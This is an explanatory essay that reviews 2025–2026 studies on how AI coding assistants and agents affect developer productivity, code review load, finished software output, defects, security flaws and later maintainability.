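Developers sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the freelancers in Peng and colleagues' trial guessed, on average, that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, when the measured gain was much larger. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute video about Copilot, gave the same average. The guesses may therefore reflect a general impression of the tool more than experience of the task.

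People might misjudge the effect for several reasons. Prompting may feel easier than writing code, which makes time seem to pass faster. People may also count the typing they avoided but not the checking they added. In the company case study, 18% of respondents mentioned the time spent checking the output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. The question about hours saved also left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, so a developer could truthfully report saving three hours even if a reviewer spent four extra hours on the result.

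Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found a similar gap between opinion and measurement. They reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and classified 167 results about productivity. Of the results based on what people thought, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on direct measurement. Some questionnaires couldn't have detected harm, because someone who disagrees with "My productivity is improved" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse.

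Among the direct measurements, positive results still outnumbered negative ones by 42 to 11, and results about time were almost all positive. This is some evidence that assistants usually help, but the count gives small studies as much weight as large ones. Wittig and colleagues couldn't calculate an average effect because the papers used 187 different measures. Even "time to complete a task" could be measured in minutes or by questionnaire.

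### Trials of agents

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomized trial that timed professional software developers on their ordinary work with that year's coding agents. The closest studies each lack at least one of these features.

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared an agent, OpenHands, with an assistant, Copilot, so their study can't show how either compares with no AI. According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, 20 Copilot users who were new to agents did tasks with both tools, in random order. The agent could help in ways the assistant couldn't. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), agents made people's first solutions more accurate but harmed their understanding of the code.

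*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, October 2026) reports on four people who program industrial robots at a German company. On each of two days, eight weeks apart, each person did three tasks with an agent and three without. On the second day, they did new versions of the same tasks and swapped which three they did with the agent. The agent made them no faster except on one very repetitive task, writing the movements between every pair of positions. Results with the agent improved by the second day, which suggests that one-day trials may underestimate what people can learn to do with an agent.

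Four people are far too few to generalize from, and Fares and Herbold don't say they assigned the groups at random. The company couldn't send customers' code to an outside service, so the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model that fits on one local server and is much weaker than the best commercial ones. The result may be a fair guide for a small firm with the same restriction, but probably not for the shop.

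The largest randomized trial of an agent from 2026 studied social scientists rather than software developers. In March, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to it and compared them with a control group over six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that those with access started 14% more projects that analyze data, but didn't submit or post more papers. Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper.

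Researchers who had already adopted agents on their own produced more than the others, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

Free access increased AI use less than one might expect. In the group that received it, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group, and 42% used it for analysis, compared with 35%. Most people in the two groups were therefore working the same way, which makes any effect of using the agent look smaller. A company that gave agents to a random half of its developers would probably have the same problem, because many of the other half would already be using one.

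## How much of the gain reaches finished software?

Suppose the shop's developer and her agent finish the reset-link change on Monday morning instead of Tuesday evening. If her colleague reviews code on Thursdays and the shop publishes new versions on Fridays, customers get the change on the same day either way. The saved time leads to more finished software only if she uses it to build something else and the reviewer and the release process can handle the extra work.

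The randomized trials mostly measured coding time, so they provide little evidence about what happens afterwards. Researchers have instead tracked code changes through GitHub and company records, where developers and firms chose for themselves when to start using AI.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. The first was autocomplete, as GitHub Copilot offered it in 2022. The second was interactive agents, such as Claude Code, which edit files while the developer watches. The third was autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex agent (not the 2021 model of the same name), which work on a task alone and return a pull request.

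They counted work at six stages. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request may contain several. A *release* is a published, numbered version of a program. The table shows how much each weekly count had risen 21 to 30 weeks after a developer started using the tool.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
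| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

(Some sums are a point off because of rounding.)

The last column shows the paper's main result. Commits rise by about 180%, projects by about 50% and releases by about 30%. Demirer and colleagues added up effects from different people, some of whom took up autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025, so the sums don't describe one group of developers who moved through all three tools. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

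The release figure is the least reliable in the table. It excludes most developers because it covers only those who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption. It also varies a lot between tools. Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, compared with about 1% more for Copilot's interactive agent and about 0% more for Codex.

The percentages are averages over people, so developers who code little count as much as those who code a lot. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three generations of tools raised commits by 21%, 62% and 7%, about half the total for everyone. A company of professional programmers would probably see gains closer to these.

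### Is it the tool or a busy month?

Some developers adopt a tool because they are about to be busy. To account for this, Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the corresponding date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers with no visible AI tool in 2025 may have been using one privately. The two groups' output followed similar trends before adoption.

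They also ran the same comparison on two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers. Commits jumped when developers took up either tool, then fell back within about five weeks. The long-run estimates were no effect for GitHub Pro and a 23% rise for Docker. Docker itself may increase commits, so 23% is a cautious estimate of how much a busy spell could add to them. Subtracting it from the 109% for interactive agents leaves about 86%.

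This is good evidence that agents increase coding activity, though it doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, a developer who installs Claude Code because she is starting a large new project may stay busy for much longer than someone who buys a subscription.

The model behind the tool also seems to matter. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits settled over the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The effect didn't rise this way among the 2022 autocomplete users, whose tool didn't change during the study.

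### The weak link

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a *weak-link* model, in which each stage of software production combines the previous stage's output with human work. People have to turn code into a coherent change, get it through review, and decide when a set of changes is ready to release. If they do no more of this work than before, it limits how much finished software they can produce.

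How strict the limit is depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a producer shifts the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. Extra bicycle wheels, for example, are useless without extra frames. The higher the elasticity, the more easily a surplus of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

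An example with equal weights shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be what the AI contributes and H what people contribute, both starting at 1:

output = (0.5 A⁻³ + 0.5 H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI triples A while people do the same amount of work as before, output is

(0.5 × 3⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24,

a rise of 24%. As A grows further, the first term shrinks toward zero and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26. No amount of AI can raise output by more than 26%. But if A triples and people also get 20% more done, output rises by 48%. A modest improvement in the human part is worth as much here as a tripling of the AI's part.

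The result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if A triples | Gain if A grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | unlimited |

The published model has five such steps, from lines of code to releases. It weights the previous stage's output at 0.75 and human work at 0.25, instead of equally. Demirer and colleagues chose these weights, and the elasticity, to match the 2022 autocomplete figures. Starting from 228% more lines of code, the formula gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the later stages. These are close to the measured gains of 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%, but the comparison isn't an independent test, because they used the same figures to choose the values.

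The values also imply that unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.4%, barely more than the 9.1% the formula gives for autocomplete. In this model, there was little left to gain by 2022 from writing code faster. If interactive agents only wrote code, they should have raised releases by 9%, but the measured rise was 20%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarizing a change for the reviewer. An elasticity fitted to autocomplete may also be wrong for agents.

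A simpler reason the later counts might rise less is that some of the gain may go into larger releases. A release counts once whether it contains three improvements or thirty, and a developer who gets twice as much done may put the extra work into her existing project without starting another or publishing more often.

The model's practical lesson doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice to make teams smaller and move people and money toward merging, releasing and maintaining software. At the shop, a second person who can review login code might speed up work more than a better agent would.

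### More apps, no more users

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores, where anyone can see when a new program appears and roughly how many people use it. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google's Android store, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no change.

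People didn't use more new software as a result. The total ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed flat or fell on all three stores. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues take the rising share as evidence that the extra apps aren't giving people better choices either, which goes a little too far. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that reaches ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a third more apps still reach ten ratings. The flat totals are stronger evidence. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

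App store data also leaves out much of the world's software, such as banks' payment systems and shops' websites.

### What happened inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records link GitHub activity to Jira, where a team closes an issue once the finished work is live and closes an "epic" once a whole project or feature is complete. Closed issues are therefore much closer to finished software than pull requests are.

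Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared each firm's change with that of firms that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the timing depended largely on legal checks, security approval and pilots, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. This is plausible, though a fast-growing firm may push its approvals through faster. Counting everyone at a firm, whether or not they use the tool, avoids the problem that keen developers adopt first. It also makes the estimates smaller, because many of them hardly use the tool.

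The paper has changed during 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarizes the November 14 version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The table compares the effects of adopting agents reported in the August 4 and November 14 versions.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Records end in | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
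| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% (submission to approval) |
| Jira issues resolved | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

The most important difference between the two versions is the effect on issues. The August version ruled out a rise of more than 12%, and the November estimate is above that limit. Five more months of records, covering newer agents, or the change in which firms the data include could explain the higher estimate. "Borderline" suggests that zero is near the edge of the usual 95% interval, which would then run from about zero to about 27%.

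Finished work still grew much less than code in both versions. In November, resolved issues rose about a third as much as lines of code. Earlier AI assistants had essentially no effect on resolved issues in either version.

Two other explanations for the gap look weak. One is that each issue came to represent more work, but Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average. The other is that firms produced the same amount with fewer people. In the August version, adopting agents had no measurable effect on employment, and the estimates ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. For engineers alone, they ruled out only falls of more than 13.8%, so firms may have cut some engineering jobs.

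By the November estimates, coding labor fell by 22.7% and review labor rose by 43.4%. For a developer who used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 8 reviewing it, that would mean about 15 hours of writing and 11 of reviewing.

The November version also projects output to 2031. If reviewing continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If reviewing speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. The model's two projections differ only in their assumption about review, and nobody yet knows how fast careful review can get. A manager who pursues the larger gain through faster approvals could get them by telling people to read less, without making careful review any faster.

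### One company's target of doubling its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit its developers' spending on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what followed, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

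The company reached its goal in the tenth month, when pull request throughput was 2.09 times its earlier level. The email had little effect. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew as they used it more.

Other things also changed at the company in those months, so AI can't account for the full factor of 2.09. The more conservative difference-in-differences estimate, which compares developers with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same, attributes a factor of 1.46 to AI use. Nobody knows exactly where the remaining factor of 2.09 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 1.43 came from. Some of it may also be due to AI, because the comparison removes any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as better automated testing.

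Self-selection is a serious problem here. Early adopters produced nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers even before they adopted AI, which is why the study compares developers with their own past. But only 113 developers in the main sample never adopted AI, against 451 who did, and the people still working without it at such a company by 2026 were probably unusual. The link between heavier use and bigger gains isn't conclusive either, because a developer with a lot to build will both use more AI and open more pull requests.

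### Did they game the target?

He and colleagues checked for several ways in which developers could have inflated the count:

- **Longer hours.** Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase.
- **Splitting work into smaller pieces.** The added pull requests were larger than before, whereas splitting should have made them smaller.
- **Padding with trivial changes.** New features and bug fixes made up a larger share of the added work, and routine changes a smaller one.
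- **Opening pull requests that go nowhere.** Counting only those that eventually merged barely changed the estimate.

Together these make crude gaming unlikely. The check on splitting is weaker than it looks, though, because AI tends to write longer code. Suppose the shop's reset-link change takes 100 lines by hand and 300 lines when an agent writes it. The developer could split the agent's code into two pull requests of 150 lines. PR throughput would double and the average pull request would be 50% larger, but customers would get the same feature.

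The gains were concentrated in parts of the codebase that the company had started since 2022. There was almost no gain in its older code, some of which dates from 2012. This fits the early-2025 METR trial, where experienced developers lost time on large, old projects. Unlike the GitHub data, the company's records showed no clear jump after Opus 4.5 or two other major model releases. The records don't include which model each developer was using, so a jump could be hard to see.

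The strain showed up in review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share that a person had reviewed at all fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI had reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total also doubled, the number of pull requests per developer that no person reviewed went up about sixfold:

(32% × 2.09) ÷ 11% ≈ 6.

When people did review, they more often approved without a comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring, but reverts reflect only faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, so the company's metric could miss serious faults in code that nobody read.

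The company met its target as measured in pull requests, but it is much less clear how much more finished software its customers got. He and colleagues suggest treating the company's gain as an upper bound, since it had unlimited tools and a management that was enthusiastic about AI.

### Microsoft's command-line agents

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026. Microsoft was giving them access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands in a text window. Engineers who adopted one merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted all four months.

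Microsoft's engineers had already used Copilot inside their code editors for years, including an agent mode, so the 24% gain is on top of any gain from those tools. A company moving straight from no AI to these agents might see a different number.

The Microsoft engineers who chose to use Copilot CLI were already busier than those who didn't. Microsoft knew exactly which engineers had access to the tool, so the study could compare the two groups. Engineers who had been opening two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had opened none, and the busiest were also more likely to keep using it.

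Colleagues' use mattered more. An engineer's odds of trying the tool were about three times as high when over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had used it recently as when none had. This could help researchers separate the tool's effect from that of workload, since someone who tries an agent because colleagues use it hasn't necessarily picked a busy month. But people who share a manager often share projects and deadlines too, so they may be busy at the same time.

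Timing can bias results even when researchers compare the same people across different weeks. He et al. cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers who produced roughly 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. A developer with a feature due on Friday will probably use AI heavily and open many pull requests that week, regardless of how much the AI helps.

### What survives self-selection

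Coding activity and pull requests rose after adoption in all four studies. The studies compared people or firms in different ways, and the test with Docker suggests that busy spells account for only part of the rise, so a true effect of zero would be surprising. The size of the effect is less certain. In Demirer and colleagues' study alone, the rise in pull requests ranges from about 21% for Copilot's interactive agent to about 145% for Claude Code, and it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the tools rather than the people who chose them.

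The gap between the gains in code and in finished work is probably more reliable than either estimate alone. If adopters are simply more energetic, that should raise both their commits and their releases, so it wouldn't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

Self-selection could produce the gap if developers tend to take up agents at the start of big projects, when they write a lot of code for months before there is anything to release. The release figures for interactive agents did build up gradually, which is consistent with such a delay. Longer follow-up would show whether releases catch up. The firm-level results also show a gap, and they are less exposed to this problem because a firm rarely starts all its projects at once.

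Industry figures show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly cites data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for other companies. Across 28 million runs, activity rose sharply on developers' separate copies of the code, while throughput on the main version was flat or falling. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites an estimate from GitClear, a code-analytics company, that AI users produce about four times as much code but deliver roughly a tenth more value. GitClear warns that part of that gain in value arises because stronger developers are more likely to use AI.

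### Does slower review mean a queue or closer reading?

Chen and Stratton found that changes took over 50% longer to get approved. Changes could be waiting longer for review, or reviewers could be spending longer on each one. These causes call for different remedies, and approval time alone doesn't show which is responsible.

The simplest mathematical model of a queue shows why. Suppose changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. The average time from submission to approval, in days, is

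1 ÷ (changes a reviewer can handle per day − changes that arrive per day).

A reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day and receives 8 approves each one, on average, half a day after it arrives. If an agent raises arrivals to 9, the average doubles to a whole day. It also doubles if arrivals stay at 8 but the reviewer reads more carefully and can handle only 9. A change of about a tenth in arrivals or capacity has this much effect because the reviewer was already busy most of the time.

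In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, according to Woodruff, changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. (Both figures are larger than the 56.1% for waiting and review combined, so they are presumably separate estimates.) Extra volume alone would lengthen only the wait, so something must also have changed in the reviews.

Comments per pull request rose by 38.6%. Lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 36%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%, too little to explain the extra comments. In the August version, a larger share of changes also needed revision. Either stricter reviewers or worse code could explain these numbers. "Review time" in such records can also include hours spent waiting for the author to reply to the reviewer's comments.

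Woodruff had written earlier the same week that most teams faced with large amounts of new code approve it without reading it. After seeing the November version, Woodruff withdrew that claim and argued that the bottleneck is a working safeguard, with reviewers sending faulty changes back. This fits the extra comments and revisions. But the gap between pull requests and resolved issues doesn't measure how much bad code reviewers stopped, because some of the extra pull requests may still have been waiting and others may have had no Jira issue attached.

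By contrast, reviewers at the company with the doubling target had twice the load and commented less. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than average. A target that counts merged pull requests also gives reviewers a reason to be quick. Both patterns probably exist, and an average over 655 firms can hide companies where reviewers have stopped reading the code.

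Extra reviewers would shorten a review queue, but they are hard to find. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A company can hire an engineer in a few months, but it may take much longer before that person can judge a change to the login system.

Some of the wait for review may be deliberate. LinearB, which sells tools for managing engineering teams, analyzed more than 8 million pull requests. Compared with those that people wrote, pull requests from agents waited 5.3 times as long for a reviewer to pick them up, and AI-assisted ones were 2.6 times as large. Reviewers may be putting off long, unpleasant reading. They may also sensibly leave an agent's speculative cleanup until after a colleague's urgent fix, in which case the wait does little harm.

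The shop could tell which problem it has from records it already keeps. If changes wait longer but get as many comments per hundred lines as before, reviewers have more code than they can get to, and the shop should start fewer changes or free up reviewing time. If comments and rounds of revision are increasing, the agent's code needs more work before it reaches a colleague. It would be more worrying if approvals got faster while changes got longer, because that would look like success on a chart of pull requests.

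## Does AI-assisted code have more defects?

If reviewers approve longer changes in less time, more defects may be getting through. This is hard to check because nobody can count all the defects in a program. Researchers instead count evidence that some defects leave, such as reverts or customer complaints, and their results can depend on which kind they count.

### What researchers count

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
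|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Merged changes that someone undid | Faults that nobody noticed, or that someone fixed without undoing the change |
| Bug reports | Problems that users or staff reported | Faults in features that few people use |
| Later fixes | Further edits to the same code | The difference between a repair and a planned improvement |
| Security flaws | Usually, code that matches a known dangerous pattern | Flaws in how the parts of a program fit together |
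| Complexity | How hard the code is to follow | Whether the code works |
| Production incidents | Failures in live use | Faults that haven't caused trouble yet |

The same code can do well on one measure and badly on another. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a short user-registration program with three faults. It inserts user input directly into a database command, so an attacker can add a command of their own. It calls a function that newer versions of a third-party library no longer support, and it doesn't handle database failures. A security scanner would probably find the first fault and a test the second, while the third might cause an incident months later. A complexity measure would find little wrong, because the program is short and simple.

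AI has also made the number of bug reports harder to interpret. Michels and colleagues describe how worthless AI-generated reports overwhelmed the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl, leading its creator, Daniel Stenberg, to end a six-year-old program that paid people for reporting security flaws. Stenberg also praised skilled people who use AI to find deep flaws that earlier tools had missed. Both kinds of report raise the count even if the code has not gotten worse.

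### Why size matters

Suppose a team compares 1,000 changes from before it adopted an agent with 1,000 from afterwards. The numbers are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a change | 41 lines | 66 lines |
| Faulty changes | 50 | 65 |
| Share of changes that are faulty | 5% | 6.5% |
| Faulty changes per 1,000 lines | 1.22 | 0.98 |

The agent's changes had 30% more faults each, but fewer per line. Which figure matters depends on what the extra lines do. If the longer changes contain about 60% more useful features, customers get fewer faults per feature. If the agent wrote 66 lines where a person would have needed 41, customers get the same features with 30% more faults.

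Neither rate shows the total number of faulty changes. If the team also merges twice as many changes, that number rises from 50 to 130, and someone has to deal with each one.

Code changes are getting longer. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026) puts the average pull request at 72 lines, up from 42. DX sells software for measuring engineering teams, so this is a vendor's count.

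### Five agents compared with people

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people. The pull requests were from December 2024 to July 2025, in public GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (a star is roughly a "like"). Kraishan looked for reverts in the 90 days after each merge.

| Who opened the pull request | Merged changes followed | Reverted | Odds ratio compared with people | 95% interval |
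|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 | 0.60 to 1.36 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 | 0.79 to 1.25 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 | 0.93 to 1.31 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 to 1.54 |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | | |

The odds of a revert are the share of changes reverted divided by the share kept. They are 11.5 ÷ 88.5 ≈ 0.13 for people's changes and 6.1 ÷ 93.9 ≈ 0.065 for Codex's, or half as high.

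The five agents together have a revert rate of about 7.7%, lower than the rate for people, but Codex accounts for three quarters of the agents' changes. The other four average about 13%, slightly above people's rate. The gap between Codex and Devin is 8.4 percentage points, more than twice the gap between agents as a whole and people, so an average for "AI code" depends heavily on which agents are in the sample.

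This doesn't show that Codex was the best agent, because tasks weren't assigned at random and developers may have given Codex easier work. The comparison with people is also less direct than it looks. The human changes came from 810 projects, which contained only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. At least 8,000 of the Codex changes in the table must therefore come from other projects, which may have lower revert rates for reasons unrelated to Codex. Some of the people probably used AI assistants too.

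Kraishan detected reverts by checking later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most, looking for messages that suggested a revert. This method misses faulty changes that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. It could also count reverts of a colleague's change to the same file, which may partly explain why the revert rate for people is as high as 11.5%.

The study also has a real example of the size problem. The most-edited file received a median of 5.3 later commits per 100 changed lines after people's changes and 0.5 after Claude Code's. But the median Claude Code pull request had 495 changed lines, against 52 for people, and the difference in later commits was negligible when Kraishan did not divide by length.

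### Security flaws

Early experiments had worrying results. In one that Kraishan cites, about 40% of Copilot's suggestions in security-relevant situations were vulnerable. But experiments like this tested assistants from 2021 to 2023, often on prompts that researchers chose because the code could easily go wrong, so they are poor evidence of how many defects today's agents add to real projects.

Kraishan searched the code added in 8,933 pull requests for eight kinds of dangerous pattern. At least one appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Agents were less likely to leave a password or key in the code (0.9% against 2.2%). Claude Code was the exception, with a dangerous pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, but longer pull requests have more lines that could match. Per line, all five agents had rates close to people's.

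A pattern match is only a possible flaw. For example, a "password" might be a dummy value for a test. An early version of the search also mistook ordinary references between files for a security problem, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

The search also can't find a missing check. Suppose the shop's agent builds a page that shows an order's details but doesn't check that the order belongs to the customer viewing it. Every line of the page's code could look harmless, yet anyone could read other people's addresses by changing the order number in the URL.

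Michels and colleagues document security failures in live applications that people had built without reading the code. They stopped adding cases once they saw a pattern, so their collection does not show how common such failures are. There is no good evidence that agents' code in popular open-source projects is generally less secure than people's. There is much less evidence about applications that nobody reviewed and about flaws that pattern matching cannot detect.

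### A brief gain in speed and a lasting rise in complexity

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a difference-in-differences design to compare 806 open-source projects that had adopted the Cursor code editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't.

Commits rose by 55% in the first month after adoption and 14.5% in the second, after which there was no clear gain. The decline in code quality lasted. Warnings from SonarQube, an automatic code checker, rose by 30%. *Cognitive complexity*, a score that goes up with each condition or loop and more steeply when one sits inside another, rose by 42%. (The paper's discussion gives 25% for complexity, which doesn't match its own results.)

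Much of this was also due to size, because a bigger codebase has more warnings and more conditions. After adjusting for the growth of the code, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in similar projects. The 9% is therefore a better estimate of how the code itself differed, though the 42% is closer to the increase that maintainers had to deal with.

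Complexity seems to slow later work, but probably not enough to explain why the speed gain vanished. The researchers estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. A more likely explanation is that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The speed gain persisted in months when a project was still adjusting its Cursor settings.

Most of these projects were small, and half had three or fewer contributors, so many probably had no regular reviewer. A company that requires code review might have kept some of the complexity out. The tools are also about two years old.

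Complexity could still matter if agents take over maintenance. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), a controlled experiment, suggests that the same principles make code easier for both people and agents to maintain.

### Can another developer change the code later?

Complexity scores only estimate how hard code is to maintain. A more direct test is to time someone else working on the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, did this in late 2024 and early 2025, using the small Java application from the trial in which AI sped up the first round of work.

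Developers added a feature to an application, some with AI assistants and some without. Then 75 other developers each extended a randomly chosen finished version without AI. Those who received AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for those with AI-assisted code. The quality of the resulting code didn't clearly differ either.

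Borg and colleagues found no maintainability penalty, but their experiment could reliably detect only large effects, with a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized one and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants worked in several sittings, so the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates of their time. Developers in the first phase mostly worked the way they preferred, so those who wrote the AI-assisted versions may have differed from the rest. The lead author works at CodeScene, which makes the quality score used in the study, though the timings don't depend on the score.

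The most important limitation is that the application was small and each version passed from one developer to another only once. The median AI-assisted change added 123 lines, against 166 for the others, but four added more than 2,000. Adding changes that large every week for years might make a codebase much harder to maintain.

### When agents build on agents' code

Increasingly, the next developer to change the code will be an agent. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the functions each task concerned, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the rewrites that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then attempted each original task twice, once starting from the rewritten functions and once from the human originals.

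Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures such as complexity mostly didn't explain the difference. The best predictors were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

In the shop, for example, the original function for reading a reset link might report an error if the link's code is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty result. Both pass the existing tests, which don't cover a missing code. If the next task is to show a help page when that error occurs, the new code will work with the original function but not with the agent's version.

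In October, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own changes.

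Most of that drop in performance came from faults the agents had left in the code during earlier tasks. When agents started from their own earlier code, two thirds of the codebases were failing at least one test for an earlier change. Only 1.9% of the tasks that started from such a failing codebase ended with every test passing. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and the next task wasn't already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% interval from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better).

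The two studies seem to disagree, because Patel and colleagues' agent-written code also passed its tests but was still harder to build on. One reason may be that the tests differed. Pan and colleagues checked that each of their hidden tests matched a requirement in the task, whereas an ordinary project's tests can leave a lot unchecked, including the error handling that caused trouble in Patel and colleagues' study.

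Patel and colleagues also kept a rewritten version only if it still had the original problem, so that there was something left to solve. This excluded rewrites that happened to avoid the problem, which may have been among the best. Three of their four models date from 2025. Neither study shows how people would cope with the agents' code.

### Faster and less stable delivery

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals from June and July 2025. DORA is a research group at Google Cloud, which also sells AI coding tools. The survey measures how unstable a team's releases are by the *change fail rate*, the share of releases that need immediate repair, and the *rework rate*, the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

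People who had adopted more AI reported faster but less stable delivery. The gain in speed is a change from 2024, when a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% more instability. Teams may have learned how to get AI-assisted work released but not how to keep it from breaking.

The survey can't show that AI caused the instability. RedMonk (2025) quotes DORA's explanation that its estimates compare two people with the same traits, environment and processes, but the estimates can only adjust for what the survey measured. Respondents also estimated their own teams' failures. DORA's adoption score combines how much people use AI, how much they rely on it and how much they trust its output. A team that trusts AI code more and so checks it less would therefore count as a heavier adopter, and the reduced checking might cause the instability. Also, 61% of respondents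 never used AI in agent mode, so the results mostly describe assistants.

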